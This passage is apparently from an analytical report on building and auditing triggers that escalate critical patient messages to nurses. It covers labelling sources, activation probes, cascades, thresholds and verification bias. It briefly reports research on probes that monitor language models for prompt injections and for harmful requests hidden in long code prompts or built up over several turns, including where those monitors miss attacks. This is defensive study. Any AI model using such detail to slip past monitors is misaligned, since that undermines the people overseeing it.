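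| New duties for whoever makes it high-risk (Article 25) | Already high-risk | Yes | Yes |
| Official review of the claimed exemption (Article 80) | Not applicable | Yes | Unclear |

Article 80 is a check on providers that exempt themselves too readily. Regulators can re-examine the claim, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. But the article is written for systems whose providers relied on Article 6(3), so it is unclear how far it applies to a provider that says its product was never on the list. More importantly, reclassification only helps when a system is in the wrong class. The scheduler is in the right one, so reclassification would not help even after the patient with the clot had waited a week.

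Articles 9, 14, 72 and 73 therefore answer the objection well for high-risk systems but hardly at all for others. Those other systems are still subject to other law, including data protection and consumer law, and the clinic keeps its professional duties to its patients. But a clinic would be wrong to assume that a product's messages are safe to leave unread because the supplier's form says "not high-risk".

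Lawmakers could extend incident reporting alone to systems that read patients' messages, without making every scheduler high-risk, which would be excessive. Providers would have little extra to do unless somebody came to harm. The reports would also help the Commission, which must review the list in Annex III every year and can add new uses. At present, the companies that make schedulers have no duty under the Act to report missed emergencies, so if schedulers across Europe were missing them, the Commission would have to find out from the press, the courts or the clinics.

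## Training an escalation trigger

The message about the calf has to reach a nurse whatever legal class the clinic's software falls into. The clinic needs a trigger to escalate it, and training one requires old messages with the critical ones labeled. The labels can come from experts, from what later happened to the patients, or from a language model. Labels from each source contain different kinds of errors, and a trigger trained on them will reproduce those errors.

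### Where the labels come from

Even experts often disagree about the messages that matter most. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues had five epilepsy specialists label 503 real patient messages as urgent or not. All five agreed on 384 messages, or 76%. The published percentages imply that a majority called about 60 messages urgent, but that all five did so for only 13. So at least one specialist disagreed on nearly four out of five of the messages that the majority called urgent.

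The same study tested six language models against both sets of labels:

| Model | Urgent messages caught, unanimous labels | Urgent messages caught, majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69% | 57% |

Catching 13 out of 13 urgent messages is weak evidence of perfection, since a model that misses a fifth of them would still catch all 13 about one time in 18. GPT-5 also did well on the disputed messages, but it flagged 21% of the non-urgent ones. A clinic that kept only the messages its experts agreed on would discard most of its urgent examples and test its trigger on the easy ones.

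The clinic would do better to keep every nurse's vote. If two nurses in five would phone the patient today, the clinic probably wants the message escalated, because missing an urgent message is much worse than reviewing one unnecessarily. But the votes aren't probabilities, so two in five doesn't mean a 40% chance of a clot.

Later outcomes look more objective as labels, but they are misleading because treatment changes them. The clinic could call a message critical if its sender was in hospital within 30 days. But if the patient with the clot gets blood thinners the same day and recovers at home, that message gets the same label as one about a pulled muscle. Suppose nurses catch 45 of the 50 critical messages, and prompt treatment keeps 40 of those patients out of hospital. Outcome labels would mark only ten messages as critical: the five that the nurses missed and the five where treatment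 came too late or didn't work. The other 40 would enter the training data as routine, and the trigger would learn to ignore the symptoms that the nurses handle best.

Counting treatments as well as outcomes helps, because a same-day scan or a new prescription for blood thinners suggests the message was critical even if the patient did well. But this works only for patients who got treatment. It also fails when the clinic misses a message and the patient then goes to a hospital that doesn't share its records, because the message still counts as routine.

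Model-generated labels are the cheapest. Gatto and colleagues had a language model read the clinician's reply instead of the patient's message. If the reply told the patient to go to an emergency department, the message went in the most urgent of six levels. This method reuses the clinician's judgement without paying for it again, but it also copies the clinician's errors. If a clinician told the patient with the clot to rest the leg, the message is labelled as a case that can wait.

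*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a trigger built without any real messages. A small language model generated 3,000 labeled patient messages, and a classifier trained on the usable ones got the urgency right 81% of the time. The test messages were also synthetic, so the 81% measures how well the classifier learned to label urgency as the generator does, and its accuracy on a real inbox is unknown.

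### Reading stakes from a model's activations

McKenzie and colleagues, who also got their labels from a language model, made the most direct attempt so far to detect stakes. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list at every layer. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, where each token has 8,192 numbers.

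The simplest probe multiplies the numbers by learned weights to get a score for each token, then averages the scores. The version they used most, an attention probe, learns two sets of weights. One set, *v*, measures how high-stakes a token looks, and the other, *q*, determines how much the token counts:

score = Σₜ *w*ₜ (*v* · *a*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(*q* · *a*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *a*ⱼ),

where *a*ₜ is the list of activations for token *t*. In one message the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but the words "research" and "purposes" counted for more, so the probe rated the message low-stakes.

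A probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language-model classifier, assuming the large model is already reading the message to answer it. A clinic where clerks answer the inbox would have to run the large model just to use the probe, and would lose most of the saving.

For training data, McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate pairs of situations with the same topic and the same sort of people, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then to write messages that someone in each situation might send. The first messages relied on telltale words, so the researchers varied the tone, length, style and language, and dropped the messages that depended most on such words, which left about 8,000. For testing, they used GPT-4o to label six existing datasets and balanced each one so that half of its examples were high-stakes.

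On average, the probe scored a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one 92% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes examples and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Adding 32 labelled examples, half of them high-stakes, from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more of these examples it overtook the best prompted model. At the clinic's base rate, somebody would have to read about 3,200 messages to find 16 critical ones, which several nurses could do in a few days.

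With a sensitivity of 43% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the clinic would catch about 21 of its 50 critical messages and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of about 18%. This is only an illustration. The datasets' "high-stakes" category differs from the clinic's "critical" one, since a question about a large investment is high-stakes but doesn't need a nurse. The false-positive rate could also differ, because a cutoff that flags 1% of low-stakes examples in these datasets might flag 5% of the clinic's routine messages, or almost none.

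The more serious problem is that the test data leaves out the hardest cases. McKenzie and colleagues dropped examples with middling stakes scores from both the training and test data, so the 43% measures performance only on clear cases. They checked a sample of the remaining labels by hand. Any two of them agreed on 78% of the examples, and they agreed with GPT-4o on 87%, so even some of the supposedly clear cases were open to dispute. If the epilepsy messages are any guide, the dropped cases could include most of the ones a clinic worries about.

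The probe was also sensitive to wording. It classified a question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" could lower the score of a serious message. This second error would be a bigger concern in a clinic, because patients often play down their symptoms.

### What the 2026 follow-ups found

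An average over six datasets hides a lot. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained several kinds of probe on the same data, using smaller models. They reported a score that is roughly the average sensitivity at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. These are the results for an attention probe on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test set | Contents | Score |
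|---|---|---|
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 98% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports by doctors | 90% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts, many about mental illness | 78% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, some with harmful requests | 75% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 49% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 28% |

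Results were best on the medical sets, which is encouraging for the clinic. But MTS Dialog has only 86 test examples, and a doctor's report is very different from two lines about a sore calf. He and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty comes from the definition of high stakes, which they call loose and no experts validated.

In a second, less encouraging follow-up, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on a subset of the synthetic data. The probes were almost perfect on held-out synthetic messages, but that score was a poor guide to their performance on real chatbot conversations, which they ranked correctly only about 76–77% of the time. The smaller model, again Llama 3.1 8B, can't fully explain the drop, because McKenzie and colleagues averaged 89% across their six datasets with a probe on the same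 model. The choice of training examples and tokens probably matters too.

Ordinary test data can also be too easy because the harmless examples look nothing like the dangerous ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that detect hidden instructions planted in the text an AI agent reads. In the standard test, the median probe ranked 99% of pairs correctly. When the researchers compared each attack with a harmless version of the same conversation, this fell to 87%. Training on such harmless versions raised it to 98%, at least in the applications the training data covered. For the clinic, a harmless version of the calf message would mention the same flight and sore calf, but with a bruise from a suitcase and no trouble breathing. A trigger trained without such examples might learn to escalate anyone who mentions a flight.

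### Ranking messages instead of labelling them

PMR-Bench, a benchmark by Gatto and colleagues, avoids some of the disagreement over labels because it only requires judging which of two messages is more urgent. It contains 1,121 posts from a medical advice forum on Reddit, 388 real messages from an American hospital and 60 that the researchers wrote. The researchers ask a language model whether message B should come before message A, then swap the two and ask again. They compare the two probabilities of "yes" so that the order of presentation doesn't decide the answer.

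The best model overall was MedGemma 27B, a medical model that they trained further on such pairs. It picked the right message this often:

| Difference in urgency | Forum posts | Team-written messages | Real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five levels | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| Two or three levels | 85% | 77% | 78% |
| At most one level | 87% | 60% | 72% |
| All pairs | 88% | 73% | 77% |

The extra training raised accuracy on real messages from 68% to 77%, but on the team-written ones it added only a point.

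To sort an inbox of 30 messages, the system compares all 435 pairs and ranks the messages by how many comparisons each one wins. Gatto and colleagues scored the rankings on a scale that rewards urgent messages in the top ten and penalises those in the bottom ten. On real messages, the best ranking system scored 0.77 and the best classifier, which assigned each message to one of six classes, scored 0.66. Each figure comes from a single inbox, so the gap is uncertain. On the forum posts, MedGemma did no better as a ranker (0.61) than as a classifier (0.62).

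Ranking messages has two advantages over sorting them into six classes. Sorting leaves many ties, and the classifiers' scores varied a lot depending on how the researchers shuffled the tied messages. Also, two clinics that disagree about what "urgent" means may still agree on which of two patients to call first.

Ranking doesn't show how urgent a message is in absolute terms. The top message may be a repeat prescription on a quiet day, and the fortieth may be a stroke on a bad one. A message of low urgency can also stay at the bottom indefinitely as new ones arrive above it, so Gatto and colleagues suggest counting time in the inbox as well. Comparing every pair among the clinic's 10,000 weekly messages would also take 50 million comparisons. The clinic could reduce that to 200,000 and set an absolute level by comparing each new message with, say, 20 reference messages that the nurses have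 placed on either side of the escalation threshold. A message that outranks most of the references would go to a nurse.

PMR-Bench also leaves out the hard cases. Gatto and colleagues kept only messages about symptoms that had come on suddenly, and only test pairs where the clinicians' replies made it clear which patient came first. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find an appointment request that mentions a clot's symptoms in passing among thousands of non-medical messages.

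### Few examples and unequal costs

A clinic starting out may have ten known critical messages and thousands of routine ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether to train on all the available negative examples (for the clinic, routine messages) or only as many as there are positive ones. With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives raised sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate by about nine percentage points on spam emails and three on dishonest answers. Most of the benefit for spam was gone by 50 positive examples. On text messages, which the probes hadn't seen in training, the extra negatives slightly lowered sensitivity.

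Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write new spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the language model's style. Spam is an easy concept, and the researchers are careful not to promise the same results for subtler ones. The clinic might reasonably write one variant of each known emergency, then look for more real emergencies before writing a second.

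The developer can build unequal costs into training by multiplying the loss on critical examples by a weight *w*. For a message with true probability *p* of being critical, a well-trained model's output is then not *p* but

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

With the clinic's costs of 500 for a miss and 5 for a review, *w* = 100, and the model outputs about 50% for a message with a 1% chance of being critical. Escalating above 50% with the weighted model therefore selects the same messages as escalating above 1% with an unweighted one. A developer who trains with the weight and also sets the cutoff at 1% counts the costs twice and will send almost everything to the nurses.

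Balanced training data have the same effect. If half of the training examples are critical but only 0.5% of the inbox is, an output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 0.5%. The clinic's 1% cutoff then corresponds to an output of about 67%.

Weights on error rates can differ sharply from weights on individual errors, because the rates apply to different numbers of messages. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose a cutoff for Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests by weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. This can be reasonable when ordinary messages far outnumber attacks. In the clinic, one percentage point of sensitivity is half a critical message, worth 250 units, while one point of the false-positive rate is about 100 reviews, worth 500. The false-positive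 rate should therefore weigh twice as much as the miss rate, even though a single miss counts 100 times as much as a single review.

### Training on unfinished conversations

To catch the student's conversation before it ends, a trigger has to learn from the early parts of conversations. A developer can cut finished conversations off after 5, 10 or 20 messages and label each piece by what followed. Most early pieces of a conversation that later turned critical will look just like ordinary homework. This isn't a problem if the training data also includes ordinary conversations in realistic numbers, because the trigger then learns that such an opening carries a tiny risk. If half of the training conversations turn critical, the trigger will overestimate the danger of every essay question unless the developer corrects for the inflated share. The developer also has to keep all pieces of a conversation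 together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, the test will partly measure memorization.

The method of He and colleagues does something similar within a conversation. The label describes the whole conversation, but the probe has to produce a score after each token from the text so far. Earlier probes tended to react to single alarming words. The new one averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and trains on the eight highest windows together, so that one word can't determine the result. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised sensitivity to requests about biological weapons by about 36%. It was seldom the best probe on the data from McKenzie and colleagues, perhaps because those conversations are about a tenth as long. It may also be better at detecting weapons planning than suicide risk, because someone planning a weapon has to ask several questions, whereas a student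 may mention wanting to die only once.

In a long conversation, averaging can hide that one sentence. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them, and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%. When they scored windows of ten tokens and took the highest score, the miss rate fell to 3%. The same probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, although its training data included such attacks and harmless conversations that developed in a similar way.

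### A cheap filter and a second check

A *cascade* runs a cheap trigger on everything and a better, more expensive one on part of it. Kramár and colleagues use a probe as the cheap trigger and set two cutoffs on its score. Prompts below the lower cutoff pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, but the saving is clear.

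The weakness is at the bottom. Suppose the clinic's probe sorts its 50 critical messages like this:

| Probe's score | Critical messages | What happens | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper cutoff | 20 | Goes to a nurse | 20 |
| Between the cutoffs | 20 | Second model checks it and catches 90% | 18 |
| Below the lower cutoff | 10 | Stays in the routine queue | 0 |

The cascade catches 38 messages, or 76%. A perfect second model would raise this only to 40, because the second model never receives the other ten. If the probe confidently treats the calf message as an appointment request, that message is among the ten.

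The lower cutoff therefore deserves more attention than the second model. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels, which is a reason to set the cutoff very low. They suggest that false-positive rates of 20–40% could be acceptable in a first filter. In the clinic, that means sending 2,000 to 4,000 routine messages a week to the second model, a volume that software can easily handle but nurses can't. A second filter with different information, such as the patient's record, could also catch some messages whose text alone doesn't suggest high stakes.

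The definition of "uncertain" also matters. McKenzie and colleagues sent the messages closest to the median score to the larger model. In their test data, where half of the examples were high-stakes, the median falls near the boundary between the two classes. In the clinic's inbox, it falls in the middle of the routine messages, so the rule would send requests for repeat prescriptions to the larger model. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this rule for real use.

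### Setting the threshold

The clinic can now set its threshold by cost, which with its figures means escalating above a 1% chance, or by capacity, which means escalating as many messages as the nurses can read. Suppose a well-calibrated trigger gives these results for a week:

| Chance of being critical | Messages | Critical messages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 100 | 20 |
| 4–10% | 200 | 12 |
| 1–4% | 400 | 8 |
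| Below 1% | 9,300 | 10 |

Based on cost alone, the clinic should review 700 messages, which would catch 40 critical ones. If its nurses have time to review only 300, the clinic would raise the threshold to 4% and catch 32.

Reviewing the 400 messages between the two thresholds would cost 2,000 units, while leaving them unreviewed costs 4,000. That potential saving of 2,000 units is a reason to add review capacity rather than accept 4% as the right threshold. Until the clinic has that capacity, it can look for a less expensive check for those messages, such as an automatic question about breathlessness or a check by a second model. It should also rank messages by expected loss, not by probability alone.

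The 300 should be below the maximum that the nurses could read. Waits grow very quickly as a queue approaches full capacity, so a threshold that fills every minute of the nurses' time would delay their response to the emergencies it finds. With a daily quota of the top 60 messages, the same symptoms might get a patient a call on Wednesday but not on a busy Monday. For a short surge, it is fairer to keep the threshold and bring in extra help. If the surge turns out to be permanent, somebody in charge should raise the threshold openly, knowing roughly how many more patients the higher threshold will miss.

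The opposite disagreement is rarer and less of a problem. If the nurses can review 1,000 messages, the cost threshold uses only 700 of those reviews. Going further down the ranking would catch very little, since barely one in 900 of the remaining messages is critical. The 300 spare reviews are more useful for checking the trigger's "below 1%" estimate on a random sample of all unescalated messages.

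## Auditing the cases that were not escalated

If the clinic used the activation probe as its trigger, its nurses would find about 22 critical messages among the roughly 120 escalated in a week. They wouldn't see the other 28 critical messages, which would be among the roughly 9,880 that were not escalated. The nurses would see the same thing if the inbox held only 24 critical messages and the trigger caught 22 of them.

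A clinic can therefore measure precision easily, but not sensitivity. If it calculated sensitivity only from messages whose true status it knew, it would always get 100%, because it never learns about its misses.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination that would show whether the test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

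| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. After correcting for the people who did not have a biopsy, the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

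The correction assumes that the 40 people were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If doctors chose them because of worrying symptoms, 50 is too high. The result also depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% with two cancers among the 40 and 87% with one. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, and a single missed case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%.

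Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty the *selective labels* problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states it in terms of probabilities. A model trained on the escalated messages learns P(critical | *x*, escalated), but the clinic needs P(critical | *x*).

The two can differ enough to reverse a ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict which patients would get a stent or bypass surgery from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Labels existed only for patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive examination. Among those patients, the models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 74–77% of the time. Among patients who had no such tests, the models did worse than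 chance, ranking a patient who later had a major cardiovascular event above one who did not in only 38–48% of pairs.

The researchers' explanation is that doctors seldom catheterize someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore accompany disease. The two groups had different outcome measures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a model trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, ranked the untested patients' risk almost in reverse. Among these patients, 34% of those with scores in the lowest tenth had a major event within 30 days, compared with 6% of those in the highest tenth.

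A similar reversal could occur at the clinic if clerks forwarded a bland appointment request only when they recognised the name of a very ill patient. Bland requests would then often be critical among the forwarded messages, and a trigger trained on those messages might score bland requests as higher risk.

More often, retraining on escalated cases will entrench a blind spot. Suppose the first version of a trigger escalates chest pain but never a sore calf. The nurses then label hundreds of messages about chest pain and none about sore calves. If the developer leaves out the unlabelled messages, the next version can't learn about sore calves. If the developer counts them as routine, the next version learns that sore calves are safe. The next version might escalate 60 messages and be right about 18, whereas the first escalated 122 and was right about 22. Precision would rise from 18% to 30%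 and sensitivity would fall from 44% to 36%, but the clinic would see only the rise in precision. The naive learner that Saketos and colleagues describe gets stuck in much the same way.

In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues undid the reversal by giving some tested patients more weight. This worked only when they used each patient's true chance of being tested, including the part that depended on information the model lacked. Nobody knows those chances for a clinic's old records, but the clinic does know them if it picks messages for review with a random number generator.

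### Reading a random sample

The clinic could have nurses read 500 of the 9,880 unescalated messages each week, which at two minutes per message takes about 17 hours. If 28 of the 9,880 are critical, the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − 28/9,880)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 24%.

So in about one week in four, the nurses would find nothing wrong with a trigger that misses more than half of the emergencies. If they found two critical messages, the best estimate would be about 40 misses, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 140. The trigger's sensitivity could be anywhere from 13% to 82%.

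When a sample contains no misses, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the miss rate. If a share *p* of the unescalated messages is critical, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 500 messages without a miss, the clinic can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.6%, which still allows 59 misses a week. After 3,000 messages the bound is 0.1%, or about 10 misses a week, so if 50 critical messages arrive in a week, the trigger might be catching only 40. To show that it misses no more than one a week, the nurses would have to read about 30,000 messages without finding a miss, which would take 1,000 hours.

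The rule assumes that the nurses would recognise a critical message if they read one. Laboratories that examine cervical smears have long audited their negative results, and their experience shows how badly this assumption can fail. US federal regulations (eCFR) require them to review 10% of the smears that each screener calls negative and to keep statistics on those reclassified as seriously abnormal after a second look. In New York State, the Wadsworth Center (2016) requires laboratories to choose the slides at random from a caseload that includes high-risk patients, and to count the reviews toward the reviewer's workload limit.

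According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most laboratories that rescreened negative slides reported sensitivities well above 95%, but large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. An earlier trial found that rescreening caught only 30% of the missed smears at the mildest grade of abnormality and none at higher grades. The rescreened slides include no known positives, so a laboratory can't tell how many abnormal slides the second reader missed.

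The clinic can test its auditors by adding invented emergencies to the messages they review. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme, mentions at least two laboratories that did this with known positive slides. To estimate the true number of misses, the clinic can divide the number its auditors find by the share of planted messages they catch. If they caught only 30%, like the smear reviewers, finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 would be consistent with up to about 33 missed messages a week instead of 10.

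### Auditing a crisis detector

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards. A classifier shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot itself can direct the user to a crisis line.

The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share them. A language model judged each conversation four times, and psychologists read the ones that it flagged but the classifier hadn't:

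| Conversations that the language model flagged | Number |
|---|---|
| Classifier had already detected a risk | 456 |
| Psychologists found no risk | 264 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk, and the chatbot had given crisis resources | 77 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk, and the chatbot had given none | 3 |
| Total | 800 |

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The rate is this low partly because the denominator includes 456 conversations where the classifier worked and 264 where there was no risk to detect. Of the 80 real cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot also failed in 3, or about 4%. Those three failures were not equally worrying; one of the users had received crisis resources a week earlier. The classifier did less well than the chatbot, catching at most 85% of the real cases among the flagged conversations even if all 456 of its detections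 were correct.

A language model selected the conversations the psychologists read, so they would never have seen a case that both it and the classifier missed. To check for such cases, clinicians read another 600 conversations picked at random, without knowing either system's results. Six contained a risk. The language model had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each.

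By the rule of three, fewer than 0.5% of all conversations contained a risk and received no crisis resources. But only about 1% contained a risk, so the system could have failed in half of those and still be within the bound. The true rate is probably much lower, because the search of 20,000 conversations found only three failures. This assumes that the language model caught nearly every case, but catching six out of six is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 54%.

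For the first 10,000 conversations, psychologists read any that the model flagged at least once in four tries. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing, so the researchers required three flags for the second 10,000. That seems reasonable, since none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags in the first batch turned out to be a failure.

### Reading more near the threshold

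An audit finds more misses for the same effort if it concentrates on messages that were nearly escalated. In the week when the clinic could review only messages with at least a 4% chance of being critical, the nurses caught 32 critical messages and left 9,700 messages unescalated. The 400 unescalated messages with a 1–4% chance included 8 critical ones, while the 9,300 with a lower chance included 10.

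Suppose the auditors read 200 messages from the upper band and 300 from the lower one. A message's chance of selection, πᵢ, is then 1/2 in the upper band and 1/31 in the lower. To correct for the uneven sampling, the clinic counts each critical message that the auditors find as 1/πᵢ messages:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ,

estimated sensitivity = caught / (caught + estimated misses).

In a typical week the auditors would find four critical messages in the upper band, which count as 4 × 2 = 8. About one week in three they would also find one in the lower band, which counts as 31. The estimate would therefore be about 8 in most weeks and 39 in some, and would average the true figure of 18 in the long run. One week's estimate is nearly useless, but averaging over 12 weeks reduces the typical error to about five messages a week.

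This way the auditors find about four missed patients a week instead of the one they would find by sampling evenly, and the developer gets more examples for training. The estimate of sensitivity improves only a little, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lower band, where each message found counts 31 times. A clinic that mainly wants to measure sensitivity should read about 80 messages from the upper band and 420 from the lower.

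Every band needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for messages that had no chance of being picked. If the auditors skipped the lower band because its scores looked safe, they would estimate a sensitivity of 32/40 (80%) instead of the true 32/50 (64%).

### Checks that don't rely on a sample

Other checks cost less reading or answer different questions, and each has gaps:

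| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage to later outcomes | Serious harm after a routine label | Misses that luck or other care put right |
| Planted cases | Failures on known emergencies | Emergencies nobody thought to write |
| Paired messages | Labels that change with style | Errors that affect both versions |
| Results by group | Lower sensitivity for some patients | Bias in the auditors' own labels |
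| Time to escalation | Cases caught too late | Cases never caught |
| Review of handling | Escalations that changed nothing | Cases never escalated |

*Linkage* connects triage decisions to hospital and death records. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) linked these records for 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent health problems, in Yorkshire and nearby areas in spring 2020. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. The service had arranged urgent help for 890 of these and advised the other 310 to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, so its sensitivity was 74%.

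Of the callers to whom NHS 111 gave non-urgent advice, 98.7% avoided death and organ support, but so did 97% of all callers, and the service's sensitivity was only 74%. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* reports that ambulance call handlers had a sensitivity of 95%, yet 3.5% of the people to whom they sent no ambulance died or needed organ support. The equivalent figure for NHS 111 was lower, at 1.3%, but the ambulance service's callers were much sicker to begin with. An audit that reported only how often unescalated cases went wrong would therefore rank the more sensitive service as the worse one.

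The linked records also suggested that clinics could improve routing by taking repeat contact into account. Among callers who came to serious harm, those who had contacted the service three or more times had about four times the odds of having first received non-urgent advice. That group included only about 25 patients, so the figure is rough, but a clinic can easily detect repeat messages.

Outcomes are an imperfect test of a triage decision. Nearly half of the serious outcomes came more than a week after the first call, and some of those callers may not have been very ill when they rang. Patients also don't always follow advice. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to emergency department records and found that 11% of callers told to care for themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department anyway. If the patient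 with the calf pain did the same and survived, an audit of deaths would not count the miss, though an audit of new diagnoses might.

Using nurses' judgement for escalated messages and hospital records for the rest creates another problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that sensitivity and specificity both look too high when positive results get a better reference test than negative ones. The clinic should therefore link hospital outcomes to both groups of messages.

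An audit can also start from the harm and work back. In the Polish study *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports preceding the diagnoses of invasive cervical*, researchers identified 613 negative smears taken before a diagnosis of invasive cervical cancer. They mixed in 1,226 randomly chosen slides so the experts rereading them couldn't tell which women had developed cancer. A nurse who knows a patient died of a clot will see warning signs in almost any message, so the clinic should hide the outcome in the same way. The Polish researchers ended up with only 374 of the 613 slides, mainly because laboratories wouldn't or couldn't hand over the rest.

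*Planted cases* have a known answer, so a clinic can rerun them after every software update. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), each simulated user had one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and the users varied in how openly they spoke about it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes a larger test of 810 conversations, in which 30 simulated users each talked to nine chatbots three times. But these tests cover only what their designers thought of. One of Ash's real users had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed later messages written only in that code, though the chatbot interpreted them correctly.

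*Paired messages* describe the same symptoms in different styles, for instance with and without a greeting. The study of 3.6 million message threads by Tang and colleagues found that replies varied with writing style, but it could not show that style was the cause. A paired test can test for this because only the style differs. Suppose the trigger escalates just one message in 14 of 200 pairs, and in 12 of those it is the polite version. If style made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 77. However, a trigger that missed both versions every time would also pass this test.

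*Results by group* need larger samples, because a group that sends a tenth of the messages has only about five critical ones a week. They also depend on fair labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. If the auditors underrate terse messages just as the trigger does, the trigger will appear to work equally well for every group.

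*Time to escalation* matters because a clot caught on the third day still counts as caught. The usual figure, the median time among escalated cases, improves if the trigger stops catching the slow cases altogether. A safer measure is the share of all critical cases, including the estimated misses, that a nurse read within four hours.

To review the handling, an auditor asks whether the nurse did anything that would not have happened in the routine queue. An unchanged plan isn't always a failure, because waiting may be the right decision. The Copenhagen trial, which showed dispatchers a random half of the alerts, is a better model where withholding an alert is acceptable.

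### Disagreement, privacy and the duty to act

Disagreement among reviewers can leave an audit without a single truth to measure against, but how much they disagree varies. Two psychologists agreed on 332 of the 343 Ash conversations they reviewed, and a third settled the other 11. The epilepsy specialists agreed much less often, and the models they tested looked less sensitive against majority labels than against unanimous ones. When reviewers disagree that much, the audit is still worth doing, because the clinic has to choose a definition anyway whenever it sets a threshold, but it should report sensitivity under both definitions.

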